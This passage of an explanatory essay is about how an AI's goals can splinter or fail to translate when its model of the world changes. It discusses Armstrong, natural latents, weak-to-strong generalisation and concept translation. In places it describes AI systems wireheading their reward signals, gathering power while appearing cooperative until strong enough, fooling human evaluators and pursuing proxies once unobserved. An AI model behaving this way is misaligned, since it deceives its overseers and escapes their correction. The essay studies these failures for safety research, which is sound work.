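Armstrong advises looking for splintering directly between the model of the training environment and the newest model, not between the newest model and the refactoring just before it. In the example, an agent that followed this advice would reach 55 by the gradual route, then compare its new model with the 50 red cubes it had trained on and find the second reading after all.

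The comparison can reveal ambiguities that neither the agent nor its designers could have seen in training. Suppose an agent learns to sort rubes from bleggs by their appearance, and only later becomes able to detect the metal inside them. The agent infers that all the training rubes contained palladium and all the training bleggs vanadium. In the wider world, many rubes contain vanadium. Metal was never a feature of the training model, but the agent can now see that it correlated with the reward in training and no longer does.

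Armstrong applies the same idea to wireheading. An agent might represent five properties of an object and, separately, the five signals its detectors send about them. In training, each signal matches its property, so the agent could learn to maximise the signals. When its model expands to include situations where the signals are wrong, the agent can compare these with its training and see that there are two candidate goals. This warns it that it may be about to pursue the wrong one.

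Comparisons with the training model also catch slow changes that add no new features. Armstrong considers an agent that has learned this odd way of scoring rubes:

R = cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

Each term is 1 if the object has the property and 0 if not, and "dark" means the object doesn't glow in the dark. A rube has all four properties and scores 1, while a blegg has none and scores 0, so the agent does well in training even though it has learned to lower an object's score for being red. Armstrong argues that this needn't matter when the agent can see only an object's colour, because it knows that red objects are smooth, dark cubes and fills in the missing properties.

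This works only while the correlation lasts. Suppose a red object has all three of the other properties with probability *p*, and otherwise has none. The agent's expected score for a red object is then 2*p* − 1. If *p* falls from 1 by one percentage point a month, the score falls by 0.02 a month and reaches zero after 50 months. After that, the agent prefers not to have the red objects it used to collect. An agent that compared each month's model only with the previous month's would find almost no change.

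An agent can follow Armstrong's advice only if enough information about its training objects has been kept. If it kept only a list of their colours, it could never find out their shapes. Photographs would preserve the shapes, but someone would need to keep the objects themselves to check the metal inside. The agent should also keep any judgments that people make along the way. If the designer looked at the red eggs and said that they counted, this would be new evidence about the goal, and the agent would lose it by going back to the original training model alone.

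### Chains of teachers and students

Small changes can also be spread across several AI systems. Under one plan for building very capable AI safely, each generation of systems aligns a slightly more capable successor, so no system has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. Defenders of the plan argue that alignment needn't get much harder along the way, because the systems doing the checking improve along with the systems being checked.

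In an online debate about the plan, a critic supposed that alignment had a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of surviving ten of them is about 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving 34 is about half. The critic's stronger objection is that different levels of ability bring different kinds of problem. Learning not to invent facts may make a system a better overseer, but it doesn't make it much better at stopping its successor from flattering people. The defender could answer that independence is too pessimistic, since a method that has worked ten times is probably a good one. But that reasoning depends on the next problem resembling the previous ten.

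Researchers have studied one step in such a chain under the name *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and find that the student can outperform its teacher. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), Abram Demski compares this to learning from a textbook full of typing errors. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn most of the errors, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Theoretical work supports the comparison, finding that the method succeeds when the student model can't reproduce its teacher's mistakes without making others elsewhere.

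A large gap between teacher and student removes this protection. Demski expects that a sufficiently strong student, given enough labels, would learn to imitate a very weak teacher, including its mistakes. In the original experiments, the method worked in some cases across seven orders of magnitude of scale. It did not work very well for training reward models, which learn what to reward and so are the most relevant to preserving a goal.

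Small steps do seem safer here, and the reason also explains the trouble with the red eggs. The student in Demski's comparison cannot represent the typing errors, and the agent that sees only colour cannot represent the possibility that its goal is about cubes. In both cases, a limited vocabulary rules out some readings from the start. This helps if those readings are mistakes but does harm if one of them is what the designer meant. A designer who divides a large change into small ones may still not know which case applies.

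Demski is interested in this because people often learn from models they know to be wrong, such as electrons circling a nucleus like planets. Demski thinks progress on what a student should take from a simplified model would also be progress on ontological crises. The article suggests that a strong model should treat a weak model's labels as limited evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update on a label makes the strong model certain of it, while a softer update might only double the odds in its favour, from 2:1 to 4:1.

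The total influence of the weak model also needs a limit. Twenty doublings in favour of the same hypothesis would multiply its odds by more than a million. If the first label doubled the odds and each later label added half as many doublings as the one before, no number of labels could multiply the odds by more than four. An agent that treated its old colour-only model this way would favour counting red objects when it first saw shapes, but would still consider counting cubes. Demski concedes that the proposal offers no more hope than existing methods of generalising to very different situations.

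### Noticing that the model has changed

An agent can compare its old and new models only if it or someone else recognises that there is a new model. Armstrong gives AIXI as an example of an agent that would not recognise this, because its algorithm treats a revolution in physics like any other update.

A simplified case with two hypotheses shows how gradual the change can be. Suppose an agent begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of classical physics over quantum physics, and quantum physics gives each of its observations twice the probability that classical physics does. After ten observations, the odds slightly favour quantum physics, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After twenty, they favour it by more than 1,000 to 1. The agent has gone through a scientific revolution, but no single observation changed the odds by more than a factor of two. One could describe this as one large change or as twenty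 small ones.

This process does not harm AIXI's own goal, which concerns a reward channel and not the contents of the programs. It would be more dangerous in an agent like AIXI-atomic, whose goal does refer to those contents and which can never abandon its original ontology. De Blanc, by contrast, considers agents that explicitly upgrade or replace their ontologies. Explicit replacement has a practical advantage, because the agent can stop and check its goal when it happens.

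Armstrong therefore wants researchers to study the transition from each model to the next. Many theorists instead describe an ideal reasoner that has every possible hypothesis, and ask how closely a real system approximates it. During a transition, the agent lacks a feature and has to decide what to do about it. Armstrong grants that one can always redescribe the change as ordinary Bayesian updating, but only once one knows which features to include.

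Comparing each model with the one before can show an agent that its way of describing the world has just changed. The agent can also compare its current model with the training model, as Armstrong advises, to see whether its goal has become ambiguous since anyone last specified it. An agent that made only the first comparison might notice shape as a new feature and still see no problem with counting red objects.

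A commenter on the 2020 account suggested that people tend to feel surprised or confused when their model of the world needs revising, and torn when their values splinter. A good human assistant would be careful in either state and might ask for help, so it seems reasonable to want the same from an AI system. But the agent that learned about colour first would never have felt torn. Its feelings would be a useful warning only if they responded to the readings it had never considered.

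People don't always notice these changes in themselves. When a reader asked why humans don't seem to have ontological crises, another answered that they do. Human minds are less malleable than a self-improving AI system would be, so the effects are smaller. People also judge a change by the values they hold after it, so they tend to see it as an improvement. An AI system that checked its goal only against its current standards could make the same mistake.

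Holtman warned Armstrong not to expect any measure of uncertainty to detect every bad situation in advance. The machine-learning literature has many such measures, and Holtman thinks they are very good at preventing some failures, but none comes with a guarantee. Armstrong answered that he sees detection as a matter of degree and one part of a process for getting through the change.

### Why the mildest damage may not be the safest

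If detection fails, one might at least hope that a small change to a goal would do less harm than a large one. Armstrong's 2011 typology gives a more complicated picture:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its goal is scrambled and it can't influence how well it does | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
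| Its goal is scrambled but it can influence how well it does | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its goal has a lot of noise added | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its goal has a little noise added | Some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong thinks an agent is unlikely to lose its understanding of the world entirely, since its own observations and deductions led it to the new model. But its goal could become impossible to pursue if that goal gave very different values to arrangements of molecules that look the same on any larger scale. The agent could not steer towards the better arrangements, and Armstrong expects it would become "catatonic".

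An agent with a scrambled goal that it can influence still has reasons to gather power and to seem cooperative until it has enough, but people might notice that its goal is strange. Armstrong ranks a noisy version of the original goal as more dangerous because the change would be harder to notice, and because human values are so complex that a goal resembling them could still lead to disaster. With only a little noise, some of the safety precautions written into the goal might still work, so Armstrong rates the danger lower again, but still "high".

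Several commenters rejected the idea that an agent with a hopeless goal would do nothing. One imagined an AI system that wants only to move a speck of dust by a micrometre on a planet in a distant galaxy, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. The commenter argued that this system would still take over the universe in case such a planet existed. The commenter who had defended gradual generalisation thought that an agent with very little influence over its goal might gather resources to see if it could gain more, or behave in ways that looked random but slightly improved its chances.

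Armstrong replied that he had meant goals that are impossible to influence, not merely difficult, and that an action that helped in one unlikely world would do harm in another. Another reader answered that an agent can't be certain that anything is impossible, since its own hardware might be faulty. The objectors' argument seems stronger. An agent that maximises expected utility will act on a one-in-a-trillion chance if its options are otherwise equal, and it would have no preference only if the unlikely worlds balanced exactly.

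A different objection is that parts of an agent might keep operating after its goal fails. Suppose an AI system contains a subsystem that manages its memory and tries to improve its code. While the main goal works, it constrains the subsystem. If the main goal no longer ranks any action above another, the subsystem could start directing the whole system's behaviour. On this view, designers can't rely on the agent shutting down harmlessly unless they build that in. They would also have to specify the shutdown carefully, so that the agent doesn't try to make the universe as quiet and harmless as possible.

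The commenters also questioned ranking scrambled goals below noisy ones. Keeping people happy is useful to an agent with almost any goal, and an AI system about as intelligent as a human would realise this. It could therefore hide a bizarre goal just as well as a subtly altered one.

Armstrong's labels are informal judgments, and he was describing the results of a single crisis. But they suggest why small steps could lead to the kinds of damage that people find hardest to detect. A designer who introduces changes one at a time and checks each new model against the original examples can catch an error while it is small and the system is still weak enough to correct. Without those checks, small changes may replace a failure that anyone would notice with a series of apparent successes, like those of the agent that went on counting red eggs.

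## When is a concept guaranteed to survive a change of model?

Checking a goal after each change of model can reveal damage only once it has happened. It would be better to know in advance which concepts every later model will be able to express, and to write the goal in terms of those. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* about when this is possible.

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that different models converge on the same concepts. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while describing the world in completely different terms, so a new model might fit the evidence without keeping any of the old model's concepts. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that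 they have already picked out most of the things it might refer to. Neural networks often contain structures that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success merging different networks.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. We can also think of Alice and Bob as one agent before and after a change of ontology. The theorem makes two assumptions:

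- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Given the latent's value, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Bob's latent can otherwise be anything at all. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent meets one more condition:

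- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the value of Λᴬ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas, either one is enough to estimate the temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives us almost no further help in predicting those in the other.

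If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ, they share all the information in it. Mediation implies that Λᴮ contains all the information they share, so Λᴮ must also determine Λᴬ, which proves that the conditions are sufficient.

The converse relies on two odd choices of latent that the assumptions allow Bob to make. Bob could use X₁ itself, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about X₂ from it. The guarantee then holds only if Alice's latent is a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

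Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as the most general ones that guarantee a translation, "absent further constraints". Without such constraints, the conditions have to cover even an agent that uses half of its data as a latent, which explains hardly anything. If we could rule out such agents, perhaps because real ones have limited memory, weaker conditions might be enough to guarantee a translation, and more concepts might meet them.

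The first half of the proof doesn't assume that Alice's own latent mediates, so any redundant quantity will carry over to Bob's model, even if it captures only part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common. This is useful for goals, because the quantity a goal refers to needn't explain everything the observables share. But the guarantee doesn't cover a quantity that the observables carry no information about, such as the state of the coin in the sealed box, which de Blanc's map could change from heads to tails.

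Many sensible concepts also fail the exact test. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and their reports agree nine times out of ten. All four combinations of reports occur, so only a constant can be calculated from either report alone with the same result every time. A constant satisfies redundancy but doesn't explain the correlation. The reports therefore have no exact natural latent, although "rain in the region" seems a good concept.

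### A coin and two batches of flips

The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. Bob's mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λᴮ. Alice's redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Λᴬ that can remain after seeing only one of the observables. The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows Bob's latent can be about Alice's:

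H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this theorem with diagrams of which variables depend on which, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof. Intuitively, the bound holds because any part of Alice's latent that is missing from Bob's must either be something X₁ and X₂ share that Bob's latent doesn't explain, or be missing from at least one of X₁ and X₂.

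Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two batches of equal size, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is which coin it is, which amounts to one bit of information. The batches are independent given the coin, so mediation is exact. Redundancy improves as the batches get longer:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch | Limit for any exact mediator Bob might use |
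|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 5 | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 0.13 bits |

With one flip in each batch, the limit is more than the one bit there is to know, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With ten flips in each, it guarantees that Bob's latent will nearly always reveal the coin, even if Bob has no concept of a coin. For example, Bob's latent could be the number of heads in the first batch, which is enough to explain every connection between the batches. Alice would translate six or more heads as the first coin and four or fewer as the second, and would have to guess only if the count were five.

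Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about Carol's majority by at most 0.12 bits. The true limit is half that, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and so contributes no error.

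Grouping the flips matters because if each flip counted as a separate observable, redundancy would require a single flip to reveal the coin's bias, which it can't. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend combining many small observations into a few large ones because the error bound they can prove gets looser as the number of observables grows. Even a long batch can't determine every decimal place of the bias, so strictly speaking, Alice would have to round the bias before it could count as approximately natural.

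### Why the theorem doesn't cover splintering

Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry forward into later theories. The change from caloric to molecular motion is a good example. If both theories make the same predictions about two bodies of gas, and the molecular theory explains everything that connects the two bodies, then the older theory's temperature must be a function of the newer theory's latents.

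The paper doesn't discuss model splintering, so this paragraph is an inference from its assumptions. The agents agree on observables, so only their internal descriptions differ. The theorem is therefore about ontological replacement, and doesn't apply when the predictions change or the agent meets environments that its old model didn't cover.

Rubes and bleggs illustrate this. Let X₁ be an object's colour and X₂ its texture. While every object is either a perfect rube or a perfect blegg, the object's kind is an exact natural latent, because colour alone determines it and so does texture. Any agent with the same predictions and an adequate explanation of them can recover the concept of a rube. If colour and texture come to vary independently, the only natural latent is a constant, because the two observables no longer share any information. The old concept was guaranteed a place in every model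 only because colour and texture were correlated.

The problem remains if we allow approximate natural latents. Suppose 1 per cent of objects are red furred cubes and the rest are divided equally between rubes and bleggs. "Red" and "smooth" are then both natural latents to within 0.07 bits, and each nearly determines the other, but every red furred cube fits one concept and not the other. The average error is small because these cubes are rare on the conveyor belt, but it could be disastrous for an agent that can manufacture more of them.

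*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in concepts. In an example with invented numbers, two screens each show 1,000 random binary digits. Alice thinks there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that the second screen copies the first, and otherwise expects the screens to be independent. Bob swaps those two probabilities. Their predictions diverge by less than 10 bits in either direction, but Alice's natural latent is the whole string of 1,000 digits and Bob's is a constant, each to within about one bit of error.

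The two agents could settle which of them was right by looking at the screens, so their theories are easy to tell apart. Still, the case shows that the theorem can't be extended in the obvious way to a new theory that slightly corrects the old one. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, someone who appears to be one of the authors concedes that the agreement condition isn't robust to approximation, but mentions another version of the theory that partly avoids the problem.

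### Concepts with several parts

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is more general and allows a model to have many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, and each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the pile small, so material that several answers need, such as differential equations for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, should get its own notebook.

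Eisenstat proved that any two systems of notebooks must approximately correspond if their piles are close enough to the smallest possible size. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single notebook holds everything that the answers share.

Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and that some data can't be condensed perfectly, or even nearly so. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, a path made of many random steps. Two people might summarise the same walk by recording its position at different points. Each of one person's variables can then depend on a few of the other's, with no one-to-one match between them. The agenda includes the question of whether any stronger result is possible.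 Condensation also still compares two descriptions of the same variables with the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover splintering either.

Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* covers the opposite case, where the older model is wrong in its details but still useful. One example is a goal measured in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health. This is a decent rough model of what people want from medicine, but nobody should want a powerful agent to take it literally.

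The article also shows why matching up two models' hypotheses may not be enough. Suppose a weak model is undecided between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and a stronger model has a counterpart for each. Sampling the weak model's predictions one flip at a time produces a mix of heads and tails. The strong model may have no hypothesis that fits this mix, because neither counterpart is a fair coin. Demski's proposal to treat the weak model as limited evidence is meant for cases like these, where the two models disagree and the natural latents theorem doesn't apply.

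### Translating a person's features

An AI system that learns from human feedback also has to relate its own ontology to that of the person judging it. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it a good score when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the good score as a judgment of what the evaluators believed had happened, which requires the system to model their concepts and beliefs.

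In their account, a person describes each possible course of events, ξ, by a list of feature strengths, λ(ξ). The value of ξ is a weighted sum of these, with one weight for each feature. For each observation *o*, such as a video, the person also has a list of believed strengths, ε(*o*), which may be wrong. The AI system's model has its own lists, λ̂(ξ) and ε̂(*o*). Here ε̂(*o*) describes what the person believes, but in the system's features. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear map Ψ that turns the system's features into the person's:

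Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every course of events ξ

It is *belief-compatible* if it also translates the beliefs correctly:

Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*) for every observation *o*

Suppose a cleaning robot's features are grams of flour and grams of grease on a kitchen floor, while its owner thinks only in terms of mess. If mess is the amount of flour plus twice the amount of grease, the translation is linear. An owner who values each unit of mess at −3 has the same preferences as a robot with weights of −3 for flour and −6 for grease.

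Lang and Forré prove that if a belief-compatible translation exists, the system's model can represent every goal and every pattern of feedback that the person's model can. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity within the system's model, then fitting weights to the feedback recovers the person's true values, even if nobody knows the translation or the person's list of features. Lang and Forré hope to build such models from large pretrained neural networks, because researchers have found linear maps from the internal states of language models to features that people can interpret.

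A translation doesn't always exist. If the robot's features don't distinguish between air and carbon monoxide, no map from those features can recover the difference, which matters to the people in the room. Even when a translation exists, it may not be linear. A system that represents the length and width of a rug has enough information to calculate its area, but doubling both sides multiplies the area by four, while a linear map would only double it.

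A translation can also fail because of the person's mistakes. Suppose that in the robot hand's model, the evaluators always see the truth. The model then uses the same list of features for a hand that is only in front of a ball and for what the evaluators believe when they watch the video. Ψ would have to translate that list as "not grasped" for the event and "grasped" for the belief, which is impossible.

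A goal can remain ambiguous even after a perfect translation. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one piece has a vulnerability, and the evaluator misses it, so the scores are equally consistent with disliking vulnerabilities and with liking them. Adding a fifth piece, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity. The evaluator can still miss the first vulnerability, as long as the system's model records that the evaluator missed it.

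More than one translation may also satisfy the definition. Suppose a system represents colour and shape, and all the animals it has seen are black cats or white dogs. A map that translates "black" as "cat" satisfies the definition, and so does one that translates "cat-shaped" as "cat". The two maps agree about all of these animals but disagree about a white cat or a black dog. Linear translations, like natural latents, can relate two vocabularies for a fixed set of cases without determining what either implies for new cases.

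### Would a capable AI share our concepts?

John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a major disagreement about whether a translation would exist for a very capable AI system. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will converge on roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks the hypothesis is probably right and that Yudkowsky basically rejects it. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being correct, and says that a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable if it were.

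The argument for such pessimism is that human instructions and values would have no faithful counterpart in the system's ontology. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would act on its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted the concept equally well but needed fewer resources. In Wentworth's more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long in the system's internal language, so designers would have to be very precise to instil it.

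Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a later reply to Wentworth, he qualifies this. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, because electrons are useful for predicting the natural world. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern possible actions, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since an AI may have nothing like the human experience of effort. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

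Another participant answers that anything trying to predict people needs to represent what goes on inside them. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a good model of people should include something close to their values. This seems plausible, though as the participant says, a system can represent human values without adopting them. Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about how to get an AI to adopt them, because he doubts that current methods could point an AI at any intended goal, even one its ontology contained. Wentworth thinks they mostly agree about the limits of current methods, and he doesn't rely on those methods to point an AI at a goal.

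Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, to show how a capable system could do without human concepts. Its model contains simulated people, but it never reasons in terms of people or what they want. One reader objects that the AI would have to be able to think in human concepts to talk with people about them. Wentworth replies that it could choose sounds by simulating their effects on the listener, much as a student could pass an exam by predicting the grader without thinking about the questions. Another reader thinks that an AI with truly foreign concepts couldn't use human science and might need decades to rebuild it. This objection is weaker against the quantum-field AI, which already has better physics than ours.

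The quantum-field AI is an extreme version of Bob in the natural latents theorem. If the full quantum state explains every connection between two parts of the world, then every natural latent over them, including temperature, is a function of that state. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the function is or show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Yudkowsky could therefore accept the theorem and still expect the translation to be far too long to use. Reflective concepts raise a further difficulty because the theorem covers only what two agents can find in observations they share.

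In *Dialogue*, an exchange with the researcher known as Davidad about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, one speaker argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. If this is right, at least one of the concepts that Yudkowsky worries about is less reflective than he thinks. But good answers to moral questions are weak evidence for the speaker's claim, because a system that had learned to predict human approval would give many of the same answers.

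### When the human leaves the room

One participant in the debate over the quantum-field AI describes how a foreign ontology could lead to splintering. Suppose designers train the AI to match the judgments of a wise philosopher. They would see only quantum amplitudes inside its model, so they can't point to the philosopher there. Instead, they reward the AI whenever its output agrees with what the philosopher says. The AI might learn to model the philosopher's beliefs, but it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the room, or the state of the computer memory that stores the philosopher's writings.

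All of these agree while the philosopher is there. After the designers deploy the AI and the philosopher goes home, the air in the room still has a pressure at every point and the memory still has a state, so the AI still has something to predict. But neither has anything to do with ethics any more. The features no longer agree, and the AI's goal is tied to the wrong one. An ontological mismatch causes this splintering, because the AI's concepts make the air as natural a target as the philosopher.

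Another participant, with a background in machine learning, finds this far-fetched. Engineers normally check that a system generalises by testing it on data kept out of training. A system trained on a huge amount of English should also learn to translate reliably between its own concepts and English, and would have little reason to track the location of a particular computer. Someone could also stay in the room. The reply is that the test data usually come from the same sources as the training data, so they contain the same accidental correlations, and that no test can include the judgments that matter most, the ones the philosopher would have made about cases nobody asked about.

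The objector seems right that no foreseeable system will model a room at the level of quantum fields, and the participant who gave the argument agrees that this is a worst case. But the point about testing applies whenever a system's features include a substitute that matches the human throughout the available data, whether or not the system models quantum fields.

The redundancy condition suggests a partial defence. If the AI had to predict the philosopher's speech, handwriting and votes, recorded in different places, modelling the air in one room would no longer be enough. Whatever all the records had in common would be a safer target, but it would still include the philosopher's mistakes and prejudices, and any habit of saying what an audience wants to hear.

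An AI that shared our concepts would have fewer strange substitutes available, so better agreement between ontologies should prevent some splintering, but not all of it. The classifier trained on black cats and white dogs could have had an entirely human ontology, because the features it needed to tell apart, colour and shape, are both human concepts.

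## Does a value have one correct continuation in the new model?

The designer of the cat classifier knows that "cat" meant the animal and not its colour, so asking them would settle how to treat a white cat. But people sometimes find that they never meant anything precise enough to cover a new case. Then translating their values better or interviewing them more carefully won't reveal what they wanted.

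### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for changes of ontology: if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y the way they felt about X. The article imagines a species whose members value warmth in the world around them for its own sake, much as people want their friends to be happy and not just to look happy. Their scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles.

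Some members of the species are horrified and conclude that heat doesn't exist and that the feeling of it is an illusion caused by fast particles. Others reply that the warm water is still warm, and that the scientists have found out what its warmth consists of. Picturing particles doesn't give them the old pleasant feeling, so they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles. They have rescued their utility function and still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

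The science shows only that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, which is a weaker claim than "There is no such thing as heat." Arbital points out that the horrified members have themselves added the claim that only basic ingredients can be valuable.

Rejecting that claim doesn't prove that the value should survive. Arbital compares a confused agent with two that have resolved the confusion. One has erased all its attachments to warmth and doesn't want them back, while the other values moving particles as it once valued warmth. Both are consistent, and neither has any reason to become like the other, so the confused agent can't choose between them by consistency alone. Arbital instead appeals to the intuitions the agent already has. Few undecided people would want to become someone whose utility function is zero everywhere. A human who was talked into giving up on warmth would at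 least keep the old feelings and might recover, but an AI that had rewritten its own goal might not.

The default is weaker for theories that people build on a factual mistake. Suppose the species had decided that warmth was caloric fluid and that the fluid made warmth good. If they then learned that caloric doesn't exist, it would seem more sensible to go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again than to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital recommends the same for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.

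It isn't clear how far back to go. The belief that God created all souls equal helped inspire opposition to slavery, so discarding everything that grew out of it might also discard the conviction that everyone has rights. Arbital describes several rules, from keeping moral theories unless that takes an enormous stretch to keeping only raw intuitions, and calls them all consistent. One suggestion is to let a single person look at the results and reject any rule that leads to something horrifying. But an ancient Greek with that power might have been horrified by how little later people cared about a glorious death in battle.

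### Several heirs

Heat is an easy case because one thing in the new model, the motion of particles, corresponds closely to heat in the old one. Arbital's example of a *complex rescue* is a species that had always treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable thing. A chilli at room temperature is no hotter than a cucumber, but it contains capsaicin, which activates a nerve receptor that also responds to temperatures above about 43 °C. By default, the species would go on valuing both kinds of heat, but it might instead decide that chillies had never really belonged with fires.

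Here a change of ontology has split a feature. Armstrong's refactoring equation requires the species to keep valuing both kinds of heat, because both had value in the old model. It doesn't determine whether the species should value an electrode that stimulates the same nerves without fire or chilli. That depends on whether "warmth" meant an effect on the nerves or only the heat of fire and chilli.

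A goal can also require different actions depending on whether "temperature" becomes the physical quantity or the sensation in the new model. In a closed room, an electric fan's motor slightly warms the air, but the breeze makes people feel cooler. An agent with the goal of keeping the room cool should turn the fan off if the goal is about the air's physical temperature, but may well want it on if the goal is about how people feel.

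Arbital's earlier article on ontology identification asks whether carbon-14 would count as carbon for the diamond maximizer. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier and radioactive, but it forms the same chemical bonds. If an agent had thought of carbon atoms as basic objects, its values would not specify whether the number of neutrons matters.

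Carbon-14 is so rare in nature that leaving it out would hardly change the value of existing diamonds. Carbon-13 makes up about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon. If only carbon-12 counted, and each atom needed four carbon-12 neighbours, about 94.6 per cent (0.989⁵) of a natural diamond would still count. The choice of which isotopes count would also affect what the agent made. Neutrons can turn nitrogen into carbon-14, so an agent that counted carbon-14 would have a use for the nitrogen in the air, although half of the new carbon would decay back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

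The same article compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, meaning beings we should care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they think of a mind as made of parts, they have to decide how to value a mind that has only some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and seem to have empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack language that can put one sentence inside another. Whoever redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether chimpanzees are persons.

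This problem is older than neuroscience. People who knew nothing about neurons could already see that apes resemble humans in some ways and not in others. But the vocabulary of neuroscience makes it harder to treat a person as an all-or-nothing object, and it adds many more places to draw a line.

### Did chemists discover that isotopes are the same element?

Philosophers of language have long disputed whether a word's existing meaning settles how it applies to new cases. According to the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke outlined in 1972, people who named gold attached the word to whatever underlying nature their samples shared. Scientists later discovered that the atoms in those samples have 79 protons, so anything made of such atoms had been gold all along. If goals worked like this, an agent could find the right continuation by investigating the original examples.

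On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong gave similar advice about diamonds. He suggested returning to the setting in which people first collected them, where their preferences should be clear. But any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A box of diamonds is a sample of carbon, of crystals and of expensive stones, and someone who points at it and says "that kind of thing" hasn't said which kind they mean. Philosophers call this the *qua-problem*, and it looks much like the problem of choosing among refactorings of a goal.

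In 1945 Friedrich Waismann argued for a rival view, that most concepts about the world have *open texture*, meaning that circumstances can always arise in which their existing meaning doesn't determine whether they apply. "Mother" is an example. Until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Once these could be two different women, the old meaning of the word didn't determine which of them was the mother.

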